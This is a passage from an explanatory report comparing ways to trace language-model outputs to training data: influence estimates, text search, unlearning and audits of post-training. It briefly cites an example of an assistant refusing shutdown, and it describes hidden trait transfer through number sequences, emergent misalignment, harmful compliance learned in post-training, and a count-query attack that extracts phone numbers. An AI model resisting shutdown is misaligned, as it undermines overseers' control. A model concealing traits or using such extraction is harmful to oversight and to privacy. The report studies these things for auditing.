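| AdamW-influence, samples of each gradient | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
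| EK-FAC, projected gradients | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |

The most accurate methods fit on one processor only for the smallest model. At 7 billion parameters, the best score was 0.633. If the predicted and actual effects both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a method with this score orders two sequences correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. EK-FAC's score of 0.402 corresponds to about 64%.

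MAGIC's 0.833 can't be compared with its scores above 0.97, because this test removes single sequences instead of random groups. Each run also lasted only 16 updates and used about 65,000 tokens, roughly one seventy-millionth of the data that OLMoTrace searches. Nobody has shown that any method predicts the effect of removing a document from the full pretraining of a model this size.

The library can run EK-FAC on much larger models, but its accuracy on them is untested. On four processors, it scored 83.9 training sequences per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter model, with 512 tokens in each sequence. At those speeds, scoring 4.6 trillion tokens would take 3.4 years for the smaller model and about 51 years for the larger one. A company with 4,000 processors could score them for the smaller model in a little over a day. OLMoTrace searches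 the same amount of text for exact matches in under five seconds.

A developer could save the projected gradients and reuse them for later questions, but the gradients for 4.6 trillion tokens would fill about 14 petabytes. This assumes 4,096 numbers for each of the smaller model's 196 layers, at two bytes per number. Trajectory methods would also need gradients from many points in the run. The developer has to record these during training, because an outsider cannot recover them from the published weights.

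## Whether text matching and influence estimates find the same documents

Exact search takes much less compute than influence estimation, so an auditor would like to use it instead. This only works if training text that resembles an output is likely to have influenced that output, which is the heuristic behind OLMoTrace. This assumption needs testing for neural networks, and most of the tests use simple facts because it is fairly easy to tell which passages state a fact.

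### Passages that state a fact

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) ran the first large comparison in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a multilingual model, mT5-base, on Wikipedia sentences with one name or phrase masked out. They picked facts the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, so it had presumably learned them from those sentences. Each method ranked a pool of candidates made up of every sentence stating the fact, the 100 best matches by BM25, 100 sentences with the same answer, and 100 random ones.

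The score was the *mean reciprocal rank*. A method gets 1/3 for a fact if the first sentence that states it is in third place, and its score is the average over all facts. BM25, which matches words without using the model, scored 0.776. The best method that used the model combined TracIn's gradient products with the similarity of the model's internal states, and scored 0.677.

Akyürek's team suspected that the test favoured BM25, because Wikipedia sentences about a fact usually contain the same names as the question. Also, when a model already predicts a fact well, the gradient for that fact is close to zero, so a gradient method has little to detect. The team therefore repeated the test with invented facts about 5,000 made-up entities. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a question and its source could use different names. BM25 scored 0.877 and TracIn scored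 1.000, though TracIn's score is an upper limit because it ranked only the candidates in the pool.

Word matching therefore finds the source of a fact well when the source shares the question's wording, and less well otherwise. But in the test with real facts, a sentence is correct if it states the fact, whether or not it changed the model.

### Passages that change the answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured both. The team trained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their gradient method, TrackStar, searches the whole corpus instead of a small pool. It reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature, scales the result to a standard length, and compares it with the gradient for the answer.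 The index takes up 87 terabytes.

The test used 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". A separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. To measure influence, the team trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged the increase over the top ten passages for each fact.

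| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, a text embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient product, not scaled to a standard length | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer 2.5 times as much. Better text search probably wouldn't close this gap. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.41 for BM25's and 0.90 for TrackStar's.

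The extra training step favors gradient methods, though, because it resembles what they estimate. It measures the effect of adding a passage to a finished model, not of removing one from the training data. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on that passage again at the end may have little effect. The passages that BM25 found may therefore have mattered more than the last column suggests.

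The third row shows the risk of using gradient methods. Without scaling, they often rank long, irrelevant passages first because those passages have large gradients. A method that does well on a small pool can also fail on a full corpus. When Chang and colleagues tested their version of TRAK, it scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates.

#### Influential passages that don't state the fact

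Many of TrackStar's top passages support an answer indirectly. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about an Ethiopian-rights campaigner in California also named Alemayehu. The model may have predicted the city from the first name. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage is about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw, which has the right form but is unrelated to Disney. For a prompt about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some results look like plain errors, such as a podcast about *Happy Gilmore* for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded.

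For facts mentioned in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% contained at least part of one of the two names involved. A search for a single name would find many of these, but it would also return a great deal of text with no particular influence.

The difference matters most when the model is wrong. For 1,592 facts that the largest model got wrong, only 7.1% of the top passages stated the model's answer. In many of those cases the answer was defensible, as when the model called Ricky Gervais an actor and the answer key listed "comedian". An auditor who searches the corpus for the source of a false statement may find no passage that states it, because the model combined pieces of text about similar names.

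### How model size changes the picture

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compares the most influential passages for models of different sizes. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would "prefer to continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all share short strings with this exchange but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One is about an Israeli government that has "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top two passages share the theme of the exchange but very few of its words. The first is a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they have to leave, and the second is about a man dying of thirst in the desert.

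In another example, the assistant rejects a deal between its helpfulness and its harmlessness because the deal would encourage "a race to the bottom". The top passage for the small model is a comment about parody that contains the same phrase, while the top passage for the large model is about designing a cleaning robot that doesn't damage the floor.

A text search would find the small model's passages easily and miss the large model's. But these are only examples, and they rest on unconfirmed estimates. The researchers scanned only about 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or some 5 billion tokens, so they may have missed passages with more influence.

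Chang and colleagues partly checked this with a different method and three model sizes. For larger models, and as training went on, the passages that TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact. This agrees with the earlier finding that influence depends more on meaning in larger models. But here the change helps text search instead of hurting it, because a passage that states a fact usually contains the names in the question. If both results hold for current models, text search should become a better guide to the sources of facts and a worse one to the sources of attitudes.

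Text matching and influence estimates also treat word order differently. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the estimated influence fell to almost zero. BM25 ignores word order, so it can give both versions the same score.

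Finally, influence was spread over far more passages than an auditor could read. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned passages (50,000 in a scan of 5 million) accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the example. The top ten documents would therefore be a small part of the explanation, even if the method ranked them perfectly.

### Comparing twelve methods directly

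Both fact-tracing studies evaluate methods by how well they perform a task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* instead compares the rankings the methods produce. It covers 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, including mathematics, code and reading comprehension. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

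One test measures how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy usually exceeded 75% for pairs of methods from the same family, although it was only 56% for two gradient methods on a general set of instructions. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a word-matching method was paired with an embedding method. Word matching therefore predicted which document a gradient method ranked higher at most 65% of the time. Correlations between complete rankings from different families were also weak.

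The researchers also inspected 60 comparisons by hand. BM25 often matched instructions and templates that recur throughout a dataset, while gradient methods tended to group documents with the same kind of answer. For instance, some gradient-based lists put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. Both tell the user about a limit, but they share few words or topics.

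These figures may understate agreement in the cases where a lookup is most useful. A thousand random documents will rarely include a near-copy of the output, so the test mostly measures how methods rank documents only loosely related to it.

The study doesn't measure which methods are right, and agreement between methods wouldn't show it. Two gradient methods that both favour long passages could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. Disagreement is slightly more informative, because two conflicting rankings can't both correctly answer the same causal question, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The paper also warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any results.

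### Influence with no visible match

Subliminal learning is the most extreme counterexample to the assumption behind lookup. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction served as a control, so the difference must have come from the numbers.

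A search of this fine-tuning data for "owl" would return no matches. The team also read many examples and had language models look for hidden traits, but neither method reliably found them. Preferences for other animals and for trees passed to student models in the same way, as did harmful behaviour.

The effect generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by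 ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The product of this movement with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the trait will be, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged.

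Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. *LoRA* is a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of this addition. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared in their tests.

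It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. At rank 32, the share fell from 50% to 13% when the team trained with Qwen's usual system prompt but tested without it. Switching off the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed most of the effect, so training had linked the trait to a word that was present throughout.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes the GPT models that Cloud's team used. But the results make it less likely that traits commonly spread this way in pretraining, which adjusts all the weights and uses text from many sources. Subliminal learning shows that an auditor can't rule out influence just because there is no visible resemblance, but it doesn't show that such influence is common.

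A gradient method could in principle detect the effect, since gradients don't depend on whether a person sees a connection. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others that traced the effect to the tokens where a teacher with the trait would produce something different from a model without it. Masking those tokens during training eliminated the effect. The evidence was in the data, but only comparing models could identify it.

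### When lookup is good enough

Lookup can reasonably stand in for influence when an output is a long, distinctive passage that the model is unlikely to have composed independently, though an auditor should also search for near-copies. It is also reasonable for a specific fact that people nearly always express with the same names. BM25's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 0.83 points, about 40% of the rise from TrackStar's passages. A word search therefore does find text that affects the model, but it doesn't reliably find the text with the greatest effect.

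Text matching is a poor substitute for influence estimates when explaining a wrong answer that no document states, a refusal, an opinion or the way an answer is structured. The influential text may then share a theme or format with the output but hardly any words. The same problem arises with translated material, at least in large models.

A common compromise is to narrow the corpus with a word search and compute influence only for the documents that remain. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* tried this and warns that it biases the results towards shared words. An auditor who does this can't cite overlap between the output and the top documents as evidence that the model copied, because the word search has already removed most documents without any overlap. Adding a random sample of the other documents would at least show whether the search is missing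 influential ones. The researchers estimated that they would usually have to scan about 5 million unfiltered passages to find ten as influential as the ten best from the word search.

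## What the methods are worth in real audits

The best method depends on what the auditor wants to know. Text matching may be enough for a company checking a block of generated code before shipping it, but a developer can't use it to find out why a model has begun to answer harmful requests. Cost and access matter as much as accuracy. The methods that come closest to showing causes need training data that most leading developers keep secret.

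### Copied code

Programmers already use exact matching in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), a filter introduced that June lets users block suggestions that match public code for at least 150 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks. A newer option, code referencing, shows users the match instead. GitHub compares the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on its site. A user who accepts a matching suggestion gets the matching file's web address and licence name, if it has one. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match.

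To test the feature, GitHub recommends asking Copilot for "FizzBuzz", a beginners' exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. One sample log lists two matching files, one with no licence that GitHub could identify and one under GPL-3.0, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code too. So many people have written FizzBuzz in nearly the same way that the match is almost no evidence of where Copilot got the code. This lack of evidence matters less here than in most audits, because a company can check the licence, credit the author or rewrite the code without knowing how the model produced it.

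The index also differs from the training set. It leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it can miss new code and code deleted before the last refresh. In the editor, GitHub checks only suggestions that the programmer accepts unchanged, so a company auditing a finished program can't rely on the logs and would have to search the final code again. GitHub offers the same matching to other AI tools through Microsoft's Azure service.

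### Removing a document on request

Removing a document takes the least work when its text is in a datastore. In SILO, the developer deletes the document's entries without retraining the model, but this works only for text that the developer kept out of the weights from the start.

For text that does go into the weights, a developer can use the sharding approach mentioned earlier, which trains a separate network on each shard of the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, call their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. SISA also reduces retraining within a shard, because the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice. To delete a document, the developer goes back to the parameters saved before its slice was added and retrains that one network from there.

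With 20 shards, a single request affects only 5% of the data. But requests add up quickly. If K requests fall at random among S shards, the expected number of networks to retrain is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

With 20 shards, that means retraining an average of 6.7 networks after 8 requests, 12.1 after 18 and 17.3 after 39. Bourtoule's team, using 20 shards of 50 slices each, measured speed-ups that also shrank as the number of requests grew. Compared with retraining from scratch, SISA was 4.63 times as fast for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

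Splitting the data also makes the networks less accurate. They lost under 2 percentage points on the two simpler tasks but 19.45 points on ImageNet, where each network trained on only a twentieth of the photographs. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced this loss considerably, but SISA can't then remove anything from that earlier data. None of these tests used a language model, but one would probably lose accuracy too, since it depends on large amounts of varied text.

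Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, divide the data by owner instead. They first train a model on public text. Each data owner then copies the model's feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time, and trains only this copy, called an *expert*, on private data. The public model's own layers stay frozen beside it during training, so the expert learns to work with them. Shi's team then combines all the experts into one model, in which a router chooses a few experts for each token:

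$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \text{softmax}\big(r_i \cdot x\big)\, M_i(x)$$

Here x is the token's internal representation, Mᵢ is an expert, and rᵢ is the list of numbers the router uses to decide when that expert is relevant. The developer can withdraw a dataset by deleting its Mᵢ and rᵢ, without retraining. Shi and colleagues trained experts on seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts. The combined models, with up to 37 billion parameters, scored 41% better than the public model on average over 31 tests, so removable data can contribute a lot.

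But the guarantee holds only if the developer skips an optional last step that Shi's team describes, which tunes all the rᵢ together on public text. This step makes each rᵢ depend slightly on the other experts, so deleting one expert no longer removes every trace of its data, and the developer would have to tune the router again without that expert. The developer can also remove only whole datasets. If one journalist wants one article removed, the newspaper has to retrain its expert or withdraw completely.

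All three designs also depend on finding every copy of the document. Shi's team used a classifier to separate news from general web text, and any article it missed would still be in the public model.

#### When the model is already trained

A developer can't add any of these designs to an ordinary model after training it. The usual substitute is *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the trained model so that it is less likely to produce certain text. The developer needs a list of passages to unlearn, but in practice people usually ask for a song or a book to be removed.

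Jha and colleagues tested whether corpus search can supply that list. For each of six models, they requested the removal of 50 songs and books that the model could reproduce in part. They counted how many passages the model could still continue word for word, in those works and in others it was supposed to keep. When they used infini-gram mini to find passages and an unlearning method called SimNPO to try to remove them, the number fell by an average of 22% for the requested works and 26% for the others. When they supplied the exact test passages instead of searching, it fell by 99% for the requested works and 86% for the others.

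The unlearning method mattered as much as the search. On three of the models, the passages from one BM25 search led to a fall of 10.5% with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL, but UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5% of the passages it should have left alone. If a songwriter later finds that the model no longer produces her lyrics, that isn't evidence that the developer removed her song's influence.

### Tracing harmful behaviour

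Influence scores should be most useful when nobody knows which documents caused the problem. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) tested this for toxic language, using EK-FAC scores for a billion tokens of web text. Deleting whole documents worked poorly. Even removing half of them cut toxicity by only a third and damaged the model.

Coalson's team had more success when they scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless text:

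$$\text{score} = \left(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}}\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{token})$$

The two ḡ terms are average gradients for toxic and harmless completions. The team selected up to 2% of all tokens, starting with documents that had many high scores, and included the neighbours of each high-scoring token. They then trained a new model with this loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{other tokens}} \log P \;+ \sum_{\text{selected tokens}} \log P$$

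Minimising the loss makes the model more likely to predict ordinary tokens and less likely to predict the selected ones. The table compares the result with simpler filters. Toxicity is the highest classifier score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

| Training data | Toxicity, 160 million parameters | Perplexity | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
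| Unchanged | 0.557 | 25.84 | 0.585 | 18.74 |
| Without examples that contain banned words | 0.413 | 25.63 | 0.458 | 18.48 |
| Without examples that a classifier rates as toxic | 0.339 | 25.63 | 0.375 | 18.58 |
| With selected tokens penalised | 0.101 | 26.77 | 0.118 | 22.22 |

Penalising the selected tokens was by far the most effective, though it made the larger model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the influence scores. The filters only delete text, while the new loss actively trains the model against it, and a cheap classifier might have picked equally good tokens to penalise. The classifier filter also reduced toxicity by 39% in the smaller model, more than deleting half the corpus by influence did. (The team replaced the filtered examples with clean text, which may explain part of that difference.)

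Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one processor. Using the smallest model to choose the tokens for larger ones took 7.5 hours and worked nearly as well. Even at that speed, scoring a full pretraining corpus would take years on one processor.

#### Post-training data

Post-training data are much easier to audit, because it is practical for a developer to score every example and retrain the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a case in OLMo 2 7B. One stage of its post-training used 378,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

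The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed in this way. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states for the new, compliant response and for the old refusal. For each training pair, they computed the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected responses, then ranked the pairs by how closely its direction matched that of the average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

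Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top pairs reduced it by 78%. The dataset's responses came from twenty language models, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that judged each response. With 30,000 pairs removed, the ranking also worked better than either alternative. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found that training on two other public preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

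This is a strong result because retraining confirmed the attribution, but it may be an unusually favourable case. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, internal states, probes and a language model as judge. Removing the top 10% generally worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% didn't reduce the model's use of such wording. When they deleted all the bold formatting from the training text, the model still used bold just as often.

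Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, and Goodfire's case was also about refusal. Most of the other behaviours appeared even when Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours in earlier training, as part of a general assistant persona that almost any post-training brings out. If so, an auditor who searches the fine-tuning data for their source is looking at the wrong stage of training. Rosser and Lee used a small sample and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so full post-training might teach more of these behaviours directly.

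Even when the harmful data are in the fine-tuning set, deleting part of them may not help. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject starts giving harmful answers about others. After OLMo 3 was trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, so the influence scores were informative. But training on a random 5% of the examples made the model about as misaligned as training on the full set, so no single example, and hardly any small group, was necessary.

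Reading the data can work better than gradient-based methods when the problem is obvious to a reader. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and, for each method, removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. A language-model judge found 97% of the bad examples, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to zero. EK-FAC found 71%, and the rate fell to 12.2%, only slightly below the 13.9% after random removal. In Paulo's data, where every example was bad advice, a harmfulness classifier was less useful than influence scores. It therefore makes sense to screen the data with a judge first, then use influence scores to rank examples that look equally bad.

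The model used to compute the scores also matters. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them and only partly carried over to other model families. Coalson's team, however, could use a small model to select toxic tokens for larger ones.

#### When the cause is a reward

The original cause of a model's behavior is sometimes not a document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

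OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the automatic score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. A word search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins, and OpenAI believes that reusing the models' own outputs as training text reinforced the habit.

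The evidence is persuasive, though OpenAI doesn't report confirming it by retraining a model without the reward. An outsider with a perfect index of the pretraining corpus could not have found this cause, because the investigation needed usage statistics, outputs from the middle of training and the scores those outputs received.

### What outsiders may see

Outsiders can't search the training corpus of most leading models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, developers should give the types and approximate amounts of data, name large public datasets, and describe other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data. For web pages they collected themselves, they should list the top 10% of domain names by amount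 of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer.

A newspaper can use such a summary to learn that a developer collected text from its website, which may be enough to begin a complaint. The newspaper can't learn which articles the developer kept, how many copies of them, or whether a particular sentence is in the corpus. A small blog may not appear, because developers can leave 90% of the domains off the list. The summary only outlines the corpus, so nobody can use it to look up a chatbot's answer.

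Courts have let very few people examine training data much more closely. In a copyright case that authors brought against OpenAI in California, a 2024 protocol let the authors' representatives inspect training data at the company's office, on a secured computer without internet access. The protocol required confidentiality and restricted copying. In the case that *The New York Times* brought in New York, OpenAI provided virtual machines for searching its data. The newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their work. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

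Inspection of this kind can establish that a work was in the data, which is often what a copyright case needs. It doesn't help a member of the public who wants to trace an answer, because only the parties get access and they can't share what they find. The experts also get only text to search. They would also need the weights and a great deal of computing power to test whether an article caused an output.

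Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. A company could therefore run the search itself and show users the matches without releasing the corpus. Users would have to trust that the index was complete, though an independent inspector could check this.

### What an open index exposes

Public indexes also have risks. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the training data easier to find. Anyone can already download some training corpora, but an index makes it much quicker and easier to search them for a person's name.

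Hiding the documents and publishing only counts would not fully solve this. Suppose an attacker knows all of a sentence on a web page except the ten-digit phone number at the end. The attacker can search for the known text followed by each possible first digit, keep the digit with a count above zero, and repeat for the next digit, recovering the whole number in at most 100 searches. A minimum query length, like Copilot's 150 characters, would make this harder, but not if the number follows a long passage of standard text. Limiting the number of searches and removing personal data before indexing would help more.

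Copyright owners face a similar trade-off. If a program can rebuild documents from an index, the index contains the works themselves, so its operator may need permission to publish it. But the same index lets authors discover that their work is in the corpus and ask for its removal. Matlin and colleagues note that attribution results, by mapping which data support which abilities, could also guide someone who wants to plant harmful text in a training set.

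### Which method for which question

The table assumes the auditor can get the access listed. An outsider auditing a closed commercial model can usually carry out only the checks on generated code and cited pages.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these words occur in the training text? | Exact search, including shorter pieces to catch near-copies | An index of the corpus | Seconds per answer, after days of indexing | Whether the passages affected the output |
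| Does this generated code match public code? | Copilot's code referencing | A Copilot account | Automatic | Private and deleted code, and whether Copilot learned from the match |
| Was this document in a secret corpus? | Membership tests | Token probabilities | A few runs of the model | Almost everything, for a single ordinary sentence |
| Which passages raised this token's probability? | Listing the datastore neighbours or counted passages | A model built this way, with its index or logs | One search per token | The network's share of the probability |
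| Does the cited page support the statement? | Reading the page | The page | Minutes per statement | Whether the model relied on it |
| Did the answer depend on a retrieved passage? | Running the model again without some of the passages | The prompt and token probabilities | About 32 runs for a long prompt | Which training data shaped the answer |
| Which training examples led to this behaviour? | Ranking by a judge model, internal states or influence, then retraining | Weights, training data and code | From about $30 to rank a post-training set to years of processor time for a full corpus | Causes in an earlier stage or in the rewards |
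| Would the output be different without this document? | Retraining with and without it | The complete data and training set-up | Several full training runs, or one if the developer can repeat the original exactly | Interchangeable documents, unless the auditor removes them together |
| Can the developer remove this document exactly? | Deleting datastore entries, retraining a shard or dropping an expert | A model designed for removal | From almost nothing to retraining one part | Copies elsewhere in the training data |
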